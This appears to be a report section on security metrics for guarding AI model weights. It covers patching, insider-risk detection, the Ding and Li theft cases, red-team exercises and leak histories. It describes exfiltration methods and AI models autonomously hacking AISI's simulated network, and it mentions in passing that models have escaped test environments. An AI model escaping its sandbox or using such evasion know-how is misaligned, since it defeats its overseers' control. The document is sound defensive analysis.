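Suppose a developer cuts its open critical flaws from 150 to 60 in a month, mainly by updating office laptops. Over the same month, overdue flaws on paths to the weights rise from one to four because the team that runs the training cluster has put off a restart. The second figure is the one the chief executive should see, although the first looks like progress. One overdue flaw that attackers are known to exploit is enough for a red alert, since the deadline allows for ordinary delay. For reachable flaws with no known exploitation,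 the company could set the amber threshold at one and adjust it after a few quarters.

Managers could lower the figure by leaving machines off the map or by declaring flaws unreachable. The board should therefore see how many machines the map covers and how many flaws staff have declared unreachable. Independent testers can try to reach a sample of those flaws, say 20. If they reach three, the figure is too low, and the map needs work before anyone relies on it.

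The indicator cannot count a zero-day that only the attacker knows about. Against a capable state, a score of zero means the intruder needs a harder way in, and the developer still depends on its monitors and its limits on outgoing data.

This indicator also changes only after a deadline has passed, but a patching drill gives earlier warning. Once a quarter, staff install a harmless update on every machine on the paths to the weights, including the cluster in the middle of a training run, and record how long it takes to update the last machine. If the drill takes nine days, the company cannot meet a three-day deadline, and the board can learn this before the company has to patch a flaw that attackers are exploiting.

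## Detection studies on insider-risk flags and false alarms

Faster patching does not stop an employee who already has permission to open the weights from stealing them. To find potential thieves, companies run insider-risk programmes, which monitor staff and flag anyone whose behaviour looks suspicious. Thieves are so rare among employees that most of the people flagged will be innocent, even if the software is good.

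### The signals and how software scores them

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, Google logged file transfers, badge scans, login addresses and two-factor authentication. Automated tools and human analysts then searched the combined records. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the system sent the security team an "Impossible Location Signal".

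Insider-risk programmes commonly look for six kinds of signal.

| Signal | What the company might see | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual downloads | Far more files copied than in an ordinary month | A new project or a new laptop |
| Access outside a role | A language-model researcher opening chip designs | Helping another team |
| Travel | A login from a country the employee did not report visiting | A family emergency |
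| Undeclared outside work | The employee's name on a start-up's website | An unpaid advisory role |
| Resignation | Notice given soon after a large share sale | A better job |
| False identity at hiring | A work laptop sent to an address where the new employee does not live | A recent move |

The simplest insider-risk software adds up points. For example, an upload to a personal account might score 40, a resignation 25 and unreported travel 15, with a flag for anyone who reaches 60. An employee who resigns and uploads files scores 65 and gets a flag, while one who uploads files for a year without resigning or travelling stays at 40 and never gets one. More elaborate systems learn what is normal for each person and their colleagues, or train a classifier on past cases. These systems also compare a score with a threshold, and lowering the threshold flags more thieves and more innocent people.

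### Bayes' rule and the share of flags that are real

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are malicious. It depends on three numbers:

- *b*, the share of staff who are malicious, called the base rate;
- *d*, the detection rate, which is the share of malicious staff whom the software flags;
- *f*, the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent staff whom it flags.

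In a company of *N* people, *Nb* are malicious and the software flags *Nbd* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are innocent and it flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags cancels *N* and gives Bayes' rule:

PPV = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If a developer has 3,000 staff, three of them malicious, software with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate will flag an average of 2.85 malicious people and about 60 innocent ones. The positive predictive value is 2.85 divided by 62.8, or 4.5%, so about one flag in 22 identifies a malicious person. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

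| Change | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 60 | 4.5% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 3 | 60 | 4.8% |
| Detection rate of 50% | 1.5 | 60 | 2.4% |
| False-positive rate of 0.2% | 2.9 | 6 | 32% |
| One malicious employee | 1 | 60 | 1.6% |
| 30 malicious employees | 28.5 | 59 | 32% |
| 30,000 staff, 30 of them malicious | 28.5 | 599 | 4.5% |

Cutting false positives to a tenth raises the share of flags that are correct sevenfold, while perfect detection hardly improves it. Having ten times as many malicious staff also raises it sevenfold, so a company whose flags become more accurate may have more malicious staff rather than better software. The detection rate still matters because at 50% the software misses half of the malicious staff.

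Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* concludes that the false-alarm rate limits how useful intrusion-detection software can be. One of Axelsson's examples is a system that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false.

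A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without the period it covers. If the 2% applies to each month, the developer gets 60 new false flags every month, although it still has only three malicious employees. If errors are independent from month to month, about 22% of innocent staff will be flagged at least once within a year. Vendors can make a rate look tiny by quoting it per log record, since each employee generates thousands of records.

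*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring every signal is pointless, and proposes waiting before acting. Suppose the developer waits for a second, unrelated signal with the same error rates. About 2.7 malicious and 1.2 innocent people would then have both signals, so 69% of the people flagged twice would be malicious. In practice, signals often occur together in innocent people too. For example, someone who resigns may copy family photographs and old presentations from a work laptop in the same week. Waiting is also dangerous when a thief could copy the weights in hours, so the developer should stop a suspicious transfer immediately and wait only before accusing anyone.

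A decoy can produce fewer false alarms than a behavioural score. The update log for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) includes a plan from October 2024 to install fake model weights and monitor who accesses them. If half of malicious staff opened the decoy but only one innocent employee in 1,000 did, a third of the flags in the same workforce would be correct, although the decoy would catch far fewer thieves than the software in the first example.

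### Experiments on the CERT data

Companies rarely share records of real insiders, so many researchers test detectors on synthetic logs from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University. These logs contain the logins, emails, web visits, file copies and removable-drive use of fictional employees. One release has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 employees, and another has five among 4,000.

Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood (2020), in *Analyzing Data Granularity Levels for Insider Threat Detection Using Machine Learning*, trained detectors on a few known insiders and tested them on new ones. The detectors caught up to 85% of malicious insiders, with a false-positive rate of 0.78%. The fastest detections came within 14 minutes of the first malicious act. At these rates, 89% of flags would be correct if 7% of employees were malicious, as in the first of those releases. At the developer with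 three malicious employees among 3,000, there would be about 2.6 true flags and 23 false ones, so only about 10% of flags would be correct.

The rates are probably too optimistic as well. The malicious behaviour in the CERT data follows a few scripts. In one, an employee who has never worked late or used a removable drive begins doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company. Detectors are designed to flag those changes, and the insiders used in testing may follow the same scripts as those used in training. Simulated innocent employees also tend to behave more regularly than real ones, who change teams, work through the night before a launch and borrow one another's machines.

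The labels in synthetic data are also unrealistically accurate, because the researcher knows who every thief is. In a real company's records, an uncaught thief is labelled innocent, so a classifier trained on those records learns to treat the thief's behaviour as normal. Real thieves can also learn what the monitoring flags, as Ding apparently did.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about that infrastructure. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, the software that runs thousands of chips as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. They did not include model weights.

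According to the indictment, Ding avoided immediate detection by copying text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those to a personal account. He took more than 1,000 files this way over nearly a year. Monitoring that looked for Google's original files leaving the network could easily have missed the PDFs.

| Signal | When it appeared | When Google discovered it | Delay |
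|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads to a first personal account | From 21 May 2022 | 29 December 2023 | 19 months |
| Pitching his own start-up to investors in Beijing | 24 November 2023 | 29 December 2023 | 35 days |
| Uploads to a second account, from China | 2 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 | Up to six days |
| A colleague scanning his badge while he was in China | From 4 December 2023 | 29 December 2023 | 25 days |

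Google's monitoring detected Ding's uploads to the second account. On 8 December an investigator questioned him, and he said he had wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Google cut off his access only on 29 December, after learning about the investor conference, and then searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads.

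The same search on 8 December would probably have found them three weeks sooner. Google already had a true positive, so it needed a follow-up rule rather than a better detector. Under that rule, any confirmed upload to a personal account would lead to a search of everything the employee has transferred, however convincing the explanation.

The other warning signs in Ding's case were weaker than they look in hindsight. He spent almost five months in China during the first series of uploads, but many employees visit family abroad. His work for two Chinese companies would have been a much stronger signal, but he didn't tell Google about either. The badge scans made him appear to be in his American office. If he also logged in from China on those days, that was the kind of mismatch Google's location rule was designed to catch.

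In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's January convictions on all seven counts of economic espionage for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The seven convictions for trade-secret theft stood. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

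Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If that is right, the 19 months are more worrying, because an intelligence service would train its recruit better.

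### Xuechen Li at xAI

The facts about Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first engineers, come mainly from his former employer's lawsuit. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. He had access to components across all of the company's technology. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) says he is accused of taking the "entire code base". The complaint lists model weights among the secrets that xAI protects but does not name them in its account of the alleged theft, so this case should not count as a weight theft either.

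Several signals came close together. Li sold about $7 million of shares and received the last of the money on the day of the alleged copying. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and left on 1 August after signing a statement that he had returned everything. xAI found the transfer on 11 August, 17 days after the alleged copying and ten days after Li left, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers.

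The software had therefore recorded useful evidence, but nobody acted on it for more than two weeks. A review of Li's recent transfers before his last day could have found the copying. According to the complaint, he had renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs, so a check of the laptop alone might have found nothing. xAI also alleges that Li admitted the theft in writing with his lawyer present, and that he changed the password to the most important account on the day the company confronted him.

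On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order against Li. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required him to hand over devices and accounts for examination, and barred him from generative-AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files had been deleted. The order is provisional and does not settle whether Li stole anything. His lawyer raised concerns about self-incrimination because of a possible criminal case.

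xAI also sued OpenAI and lost. Lin first dismissed that suit in February 2026, finding that xAI had merely pointed to eight employees who moved to OpenAI at around the same time. She dismissed the amended version in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that she considered OpenAI's questions about his past projects a routine part of hiring. A group of colleagues leaving for the same competitor is therefore weak evidence of theft, and a programme that scores it highly will mostly flag people who found better jobs.

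Both cases show how long a company can take to notice the theft of documents or code, but they are less informative about the theft of weights. A thousand PDFs might take up two gigabytes, too little to trigger an alarm meant for weights. Nobody could move a frontier model through a note-taking application, so a weight thief would need a different method and would probably leave different traces. The cases are also a biased sample, since they include only people who were caught.

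### What the labs did in 2026

Other AI developers have added to their defences against insiders and spies. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation from November 2026, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has a national security advisory council that includes a former CIA deputy director.

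Walls and turnstiles limit what an employee can overhear or photograph, but they do little to stop an authorised researcher from copying files over the network. Former intelligence officers know how recruiters approach people, and it is hard to train software to recognise this from a handful of cases. None of the companies has published a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

Vetting also has a base-rate problem. Anthropic has warned investors that people seek jobs there under false identities, but most applicants who behave oddly in a video interview are nervous or have a poor connection. Identity is easier to check than intent, because a company can inspect documents in person, call former employers on phone numbers it finds independently and hand over the work laptop face to face. These checks won't catch someone who applies under a real name and is later recruited by an adversary.

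These programmes also tend to cover only the company's own staff, so they may miss a leak by an outside researcher who received the weights with permission.

### The costs of false flags

In the example, about 60 innocent people are flagged for every three thieves. If each case takes an analyst four hours, investigating the innocent people takes 240 hours. The harm to employees can be worse. An employee who learns that security has been reading her messages may stop trusting the company, and a researcher whose access is suspended for a month loses that month's work.

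Nationality is a poor signal, even though Ding and Li are both Chinese nationals. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 staff are Chinese and two of the three thieves are among them. Flagging all 600 would accuse 598 innocent people and miss the third thief. Only 0.3% of the flags would be correct, compared with 4.5% for the software. Assuming that two of the three thieves are Chinese also favors this approach, since any government can recruit or threaten people of any nationality. Treating employees worse because of their national origin is also generally illegal in the United States.

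Such suspicion can go wrong, as it did when American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with hiding ties to China in January 2021. They dropped the case a year later. It was part of the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ended in 2022 after complaints of bias.

Monitoring can also discourage the reports that catch real thieves, because employees who fear becoming suspects are less likely to volunteer what they know. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that 43% of the frauds it studied were detected through tips, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Fraud differs from copying files, but a colleague may notice things that no log records. The person who scanned Ding's badge knew that he was away and told Google when investigators asked.

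The same fear can keep people from raising safety concerns, because someone collecting documents to prove misconduct looks much like a thief. Anthropic planned in 2024 to encourage staff to report insider risks. In March 2026 it published an expanded policy on reporting breaches of its safety commitments. The policy includes protection against retaliation and a way to ask informal questions. For these reporting channels to work, the team that monitors employees should not be able to see who uses the channels.

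Developers still have strong reasons to monitor transfers. Without transfer logs, Google might never have learned about the first year of uploads, and xAI might not have discovered the alleged copying. Because a stolen model cannot be recovered, checking many harmless transfers to find one theft is justified, but treating the people who made them as suspects is not. A developer can record every use of the weights and apply the same rules to everyone, while requiring a second piece of evidence before it reads someone's private messages or tells their manager. Allowing fewer people to copy the weights would also reduce false flags, from 60 with 3,000 people to about six with 300.

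### Totals for a board

The number of people flagged is a poor risk indicator because almost all the flags are false alarms. If the number of malicious employees doubled from three to six, the expected number of flags would rise from about 63 to 66, while chance alone would typically move the total by about eight. Adjusting the software's threshold could halve the count without changing the risk, and managers who want a lower number have an incentive to do this. In a small company, directors might also guess who the flagged people are.

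Boards can learn more from totals that measure whether staff did the checks they were supposed to do.

| Total | What it would have revealed | Suggested red threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer alerts reviewed on time, and the age of the oldest one waiting | The 17 days before xAI found Li's alleged copying | Any alert on a system holding weights that waits longer than a thief would need to copy them |
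| Leavers whose access to weights ended on time | Google cut off Ding three days after he resigned | Any leaver who can still copy weights a day after giving notice |
| Leavers whose past transfers staff reviewed before the last day | xAI found the transfer ten days after Li left | Any missed review of someone who could copy weights |
| Confirmed improper transfers followed by a full search of past activity | Google's three-week delay after questioning Ding | Any search not finished within two days |

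The first threshold follows from the copying time, and the others are policy choices. Reviewing every leaver is manageable, since the security team would have about 38 reviews a month if 450 of the 3,000 staff leave each year. It is also fairer than acting on a score, because everyone who leaves gets the same check. The review should go back at least two years, since Ding's first upload came 19 months before he resigned.

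Staff can meet a review deadline by closing alerts without reading them, so the company should plant realistic test alerts, as it would plant improper access requests, and count how many of them analysts investigate properly. The board should see that count alongside the share of alerts reviewed on time. It should also see how many innocent employees lost access during an investigation and how long they waited to get it back.

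## Red-team exercises as tests of resistance to weight theft

Planted alerts show whether analysts investigate the alerts they receive. A developer can also hire testers to find out whether an attacker could reach the weights. Banks and government agencies have run such exercises for years, and the testers usually get far into the systems they target. A failed attempt is only limited evidence that the weights are secure, because companies run few of these exercises and the testers work under limits that a real thief would ignore.

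### Penetration tests, red teams and adversary emulation

In a penetration test, testers look for technical flaws in one system, such as one that lets a customer run code on the servers that answer queries. In a red-team exercise, testers have a goal, such as copying a particular file, and can combine any weaknesses they find in software, staff and buildings. Adversary emulation is a red-team exercise in which testers copy the known methods of a particular attacker, such as a group that gets its members hired as remote IT workers.

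The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how European authorities run more demanding red-team exercises. An intelligence firm studies who would attack a given bank and how, and testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems. Only a small control team knows about the test, so the bank's defenders respond as they would to a real attack. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires important financial firms to undergo tests like this. It calls them "threat-led penetration tests", although they are red-team exercises by the usual definitions. Firms normally undergo them every three years because they are expensive.

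In AI, "red-teaming" more often means trying to get a model to give harmful answers. That tests the safeguards on the public service but doesn't test who can copy the weight files. A director who hears that outside red teams spent 1,000 hours on a new model should ask whether they tested its answers or the security of its weights.

### An exercise aimed at the weights

Suppose a developer with a two-terabyte model hires five testers for 12 weeks. Four people at the company know about the test: the head of security, a lawyer, an operations manager who can halt it, and the director who will receive the results. The testers may attack the network, the offices and the staff. They may not bribe or threaten anyone, open the real weights, or interrupt a training run, and they need the cloud provider's written consent before accessing its machines.

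The testers' target is a file of random data, stored beside the real weights with the same permissions and monitoring. Random data does not compress, so the testers have to send out every byte. The file should therefore be about the size of a compressed copy of the weights, say half a terabyte. Because the file contains no real weights, none are exposed if someone hacks the testers' own server.

The testers start from outside. If they are stuck after four weeks, the control team gives them an employee's laptop, and after eight weeks a researcher's account. TIBER calls this help a leg-up. Without it, the testers could spend all 12 weeks on a strong outer defence and never test the inner ones.

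The exercise stops when a full copy has left, when time runs out, when a live system is in danger or when anyone finds signs of a real intruder. When CISA tested a federal agency in 2023, for example, an unknown outsider exploited the same unpatched flaw that the testers had used.

Testers usually score an exercise by flags, which are points on the way to the target. Guidance from the ECB (2025) says a test report must list the flags they captured and missed, what the defenders detected, any leg-ups, and the root causes of successful attacks. The invented exercise might end like this:

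| Flag | When reached | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| Run code on an employee's laptop | Day 9 | Nothing |
| Reach the network that holds the weights | Day 40 | Software raised an alert that nobody read |
| Control an account that can read the file | Day 57, as a leg-up | Nothing, since the company supplied it |
| Copy the file to another machine inside | Day 60 | Nothing |
| Send a full copy outside | Missed | Cut off the transfer after 20 gigabytes |

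Management could truthfully report that the testers failed to steal the model, because the limit on outgoing data worked. But the company had missed every earlier step of the attack, and a thief who found an outgoing channel without a limit would have succeeded.

### Results a board can use

Four figures from an exercise are worth reporting, provided that each comes with its definition.

- **Share of attack routes closed.** If the testers tried 12 of RAND's 38 routes to the weights and got nowhere on nine, the company has closed 75% of the routes they tried. It has evidence for only 24% of the full list.
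- **Time and cost to reach the target.** If the exercise cost $600,000 in total, reaching the file on day 60 cost about $430,000. That is within the $1 million RAND allows for an OC3 operation. Because the testers received a researcher's account, the figure describes a thief with inside help.
- **Share of steps detected.** A step should count only if a person acted on it. In the example, the testers took or attempted four steps without help and the defenders acted on one, which is 25%. Counting the unread alert would double the score.
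- **Share of old findings fixed.** As with patches, a finding counts as fixed only once the original attack fails.

The last figure needs a separate line for serious findings, since one open route is enough for a thief. After its 2023 test, the federal agency changed more than 85% of its service-account passwords, but the testers had needed only a couple of neglected accounts to take over the Windows network.

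### What testers found at banks and public bodies

CBEST is the British programme for testing large banks, insurers and market operators. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per firm. Without the number of failed attempts, this count does not give a success rate, so it is not much use as a benchmark. The weaknesses behind the successes are more informative. Testers exploited unpatched systems, passwords kept in spreadsheets and help desks that did not check who was calling. Some firms were also poor at detecting data leaving their systems.

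These firms had rated their own threat intelligence, meaning their knowledge of likely attackers, above target in every area. The ratings may have been fair, but a board that relied on them would have learned little about how well the firm could keep attackers out. The Bank of England (2023) had "again" stressed the same sort of basic precautions in its earlier summary. Since the firms differ from round to round, the repeated advice does not prove that any one of them failed to fix its problems.

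CISA's public reports describe individual tests in much more detail. The table covers four organisations, none of which CISA named.

| Organisation | How far the testers got | How long they went unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, 2023 | The whole Windows network, its most sensitive servers and a partner organisation | Five months, until the testers told the defenders |
| Critical infrastructure operator | Central Windows server after about two weeks, then some sensitive business systems; not the industrial network | Defenders found much of the activity after CISA reported the flaw it had used |
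| Government body, reported in 2026 | The whole Windows network, sensitive systems and cloud accounts | The whole test |
| Water organisation, reported in 2026 | The same, but only after the organisation gave them access | 2, 10 and 20 minutes for the first three machines |

In an older case, a CISA red team gained persistent access to an organisation's network and moved through it across several distant sites (CISA, 2023). CISA publishes few of these reports and presumably picks instructive ones, so they can't be used to estimate how often red teams succeed.

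At the federal agency, the software worked better than the staff's routines. It caught several of the testers' tools, including the program that first got them in through a phishing email, but nobody reviewed its alerts daily. System administrators spent weeks investigating odd traffic without telling the security team. The defenders were also used to their own internal red team, and CISA found that new methods got past nearly all their detection rules. A developer that always hires the same testers could get steadily better scores while learning to catch only those testers.

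At the agency, a bug in the testers' software sent eight gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the monitoring tools did not flag it as unusual. If that took four hours, the same rate sustained day and night would move two terabytes of model weights in about six weeks, well within the five months that the testers went unnoticed.

The two 2026 exercises are close to a controlled comparison because the testers used similar methods on both organisations. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the government body received thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe than the real alerts. The testers read its security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion. The water organisation isolated the first three workstations within 20 minutes.

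The water organisation's result depended on where the test began. It kept the testers from breaking in from outside, but once it gave them internal access, they took over its Windows network and reached its sensitive systems. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, therefore counts both organisations as fully compromised. For an AI developer, the test from inside matters more, because a bribed researcher or an intruder with a stolen account already has internal access.

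Both organizations were also slow to fix known weaknesses. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the report on the infrastructure operator, says testers got in through a hidden control page left behind by an earlier security assessment. The operator's staff had already reported the flaw that exposed the page, but its leaders had given the repair low priority. The federal agency took more than two weeks to install an available patch after the testers told it about the vulnerability.

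### What a clean result proves

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with *n* failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
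|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A red team that succeeds 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing five times in a row, so five failed exercises in a row don't rule out defences that nearly half of attempts would get through. In the fictional example from Campos and colleagues, one set of assumptions required a yearly chance of theft below 5%. Even if only one serious attacker tried each year, showing this would take 59 exercises in which the red team always failed, or 177 years at TIBER's usual interval of three years. The requirement is stricter if several attackers try, because ten attempts with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one success.

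The calculation also overstates the defender's security. Five attempts by the same firm, with the same tools and starting point, provide evidence closer to that of one independent attempt than of five. Five people working for twelve weeks contribute 60 person-weeks, whereas RAND's OC4 operation has 100 specialists for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks. A real attacker might also blackmail an engineer, which testers cannot legally do. CISA notes that assessments rarely cover routes through partner organisations, partly because of legal agreements and because other companies own the networks. Many of a developer's weights are stored on such networks, in cloud providers' data centres.

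Leg-ups have the opposite effect, since testers who start with a researcher's account will succeed more often than outsiders would. Results from different starting points should never be averaged together.

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one, because a single success proves that a route existed on that day. Exercises are therefore better at finding vulnerabilities than at certifying that there are none, which may be why the ECB says a TIBER test does not end in a pass or a fail.

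### The December 2026 result and how long a pass lasts

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the designers had planted no route in, unlike in an earlier, easier simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

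Each model began with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its goal was to obtain the scrambled password of the chief administrator account for the research systems, which would give it control of their Windows machines. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received no guidance beyond that goal and built or repaired their own tools.

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
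|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Several conditions made the job easier than a real theft:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching or responding.
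- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- One of Windows' main defences for stored passwords was off, and the software lacked the latest patches.
- The models did not have to send out a large file, so the test did not cover limits on outgoing data.

The lack of defenders probably matters most. In Irregular's own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved every simulated network attack but only 52% of the tasks on evading detection, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A developer whose staff respond within minutes, as the water organisation's did, would be a harder target than Zero Energy.

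Even so, $168 and 15 hours are well within the means of an OC1 attacker, the weakest grade on RAND's scale. An amateur could not simply repeat the result with the public model, because its safeguards are on. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to talk it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who stole the weights of an equally capable model could remove those refusals.

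The speed at which models are improving undermines old test results more than any single figure does. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it first succeeded in three of ten attempts and that a newer version succeeded in six. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. By December, models were beating a much harder network every time. AISI had expected the harder test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five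 hours*).

GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt against the network, but its successor succeeded in every completed run. The success rate went from zero to 100% in one step, with no earlier rise to warn defenders. Once attacks succeed, their cost is a better indicator, and it fell by about 60% between the two Astra models. At this pace, testing every three years is far too infrequent. A developer could treat a clean result as expired after six months, or sooner if a clearly better hacking model appears or a new site receives the weights. The six-month limit is a policy choice, a little shorter than the time between AISI's April and December results.

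Cheap AI attackers could also let developers run more attempts. At $168 each, 59 runs would cost about $10,000. If all of them failed, the developer could say that this model, from this starting point, succeeds less than about 5% of the time. That estimate would not apply to a human team, which might find attacks that the model misses in every run. The runs should take place on a sealed copy of the network, because models have already escaped from test environments and broken into real companies.

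Accounts of secret tests are much harder to use. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner described an AI test on classified systems, and others doubted his account. A board should not base a threshold on such an account unless it can learn what access the attacker started with, how many attempts it made, and whether anyone was defending the systems.

### What AI developers disclose

In its May 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic said it uses red-team exercises to simulate attacks and find gaps in its controls. It also regularly hires outside penetration testers and security red teams to look for weaknesses that could expose the weights, and it requires partners that host its models to run penetration tests. Outside auditors had suggested important changes to the design of its new controls, and Anthropic planned to bring in such experts more often.

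The description gives no results and omits how many exercises took place, whether testers started outside or with an employee's account, how far they got and whether anyone noticed. It is evidence that Anthropic tests its defences, which makes it a performance indicator. OpenAI's refusal rates, including an unflattering 59% for the older model, show that a developer can publish test figures on model misuse.

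Publishing the details of a break-in carries more risk. CISA deals with this by leaving out the organisation's name, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess it. The Bank of England's method would suit them better. Five or six developers could give their results to a trusted outside body, which could publish combined figures each year: how many exercises reached the planted file, from which starting point, after how many days, and what share of the testers' steps the defenders acted on. Each board could then compare its own result with the group's without learning which competitor had the weakest defences.

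## Case reports of AI models whose weights leaked

A red team has to gain access to the weights itself, whereas in two of the three best-documented leaks of AI model weights, the developer had already sent the files to people outside the company before someone posted them online. The third leak involved a break-in.

### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI, a subscription service from the American company Anlatan, generates stories and images with AI. It launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, someone broke into the company's GitHub account, where it kept its source code, and into other repositories. The image model's weights were soon circulating on the anonymous forum 4chan, and Anlatan announced the breach within about a day.

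Anlatan is not known to have given anyone outside the company a copy of the weights. It did not explain in its announcement how the intruder got into the account, so it is unclear from this case whether faster patching or better passwords would have helped. The company could have measured beforehand which repositories provided access to the weights and how many accounts could read them.

An alarm for large transfers would probably have missed the theft of NovelAI's image model. NovelAI built it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model whose standard file is about four gigabytes. A file that size takes about half a minute to copy at one gigabit a second.

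Anlatan then tried to get the files removed. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a Japanese page about suspected copyright infringement, reproduces a notice that the company sent to Google on 12 November. Almost eight weeks after the break-in, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the leaked software, along with 23 copies other users had made. The company had caught the same user once before. Such notices can remove links but not files that people have already downloaded. Hobbyists can also blend leaked weights into a new model, which then no longer matches the original file.

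NovelAI later published the weights of its oldest anime model itself, for research and personal use.

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Its rivals kept their models on their own servers, but Meta let approved researchers download the weights, as US senator Josh Hawley (2023) noted in a letter to the company. Meta said it would approve applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop.

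LLaMA leaked despite Meta's approval process for access. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that a torrent of the model appeared on 4chan on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the model.

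Meta did not publish the number of researchers it had approved, though it later said it had received more than 100,000 requests. The number of approved recipients was the obvious metric, and Meta could have updated it every hour. If each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000.

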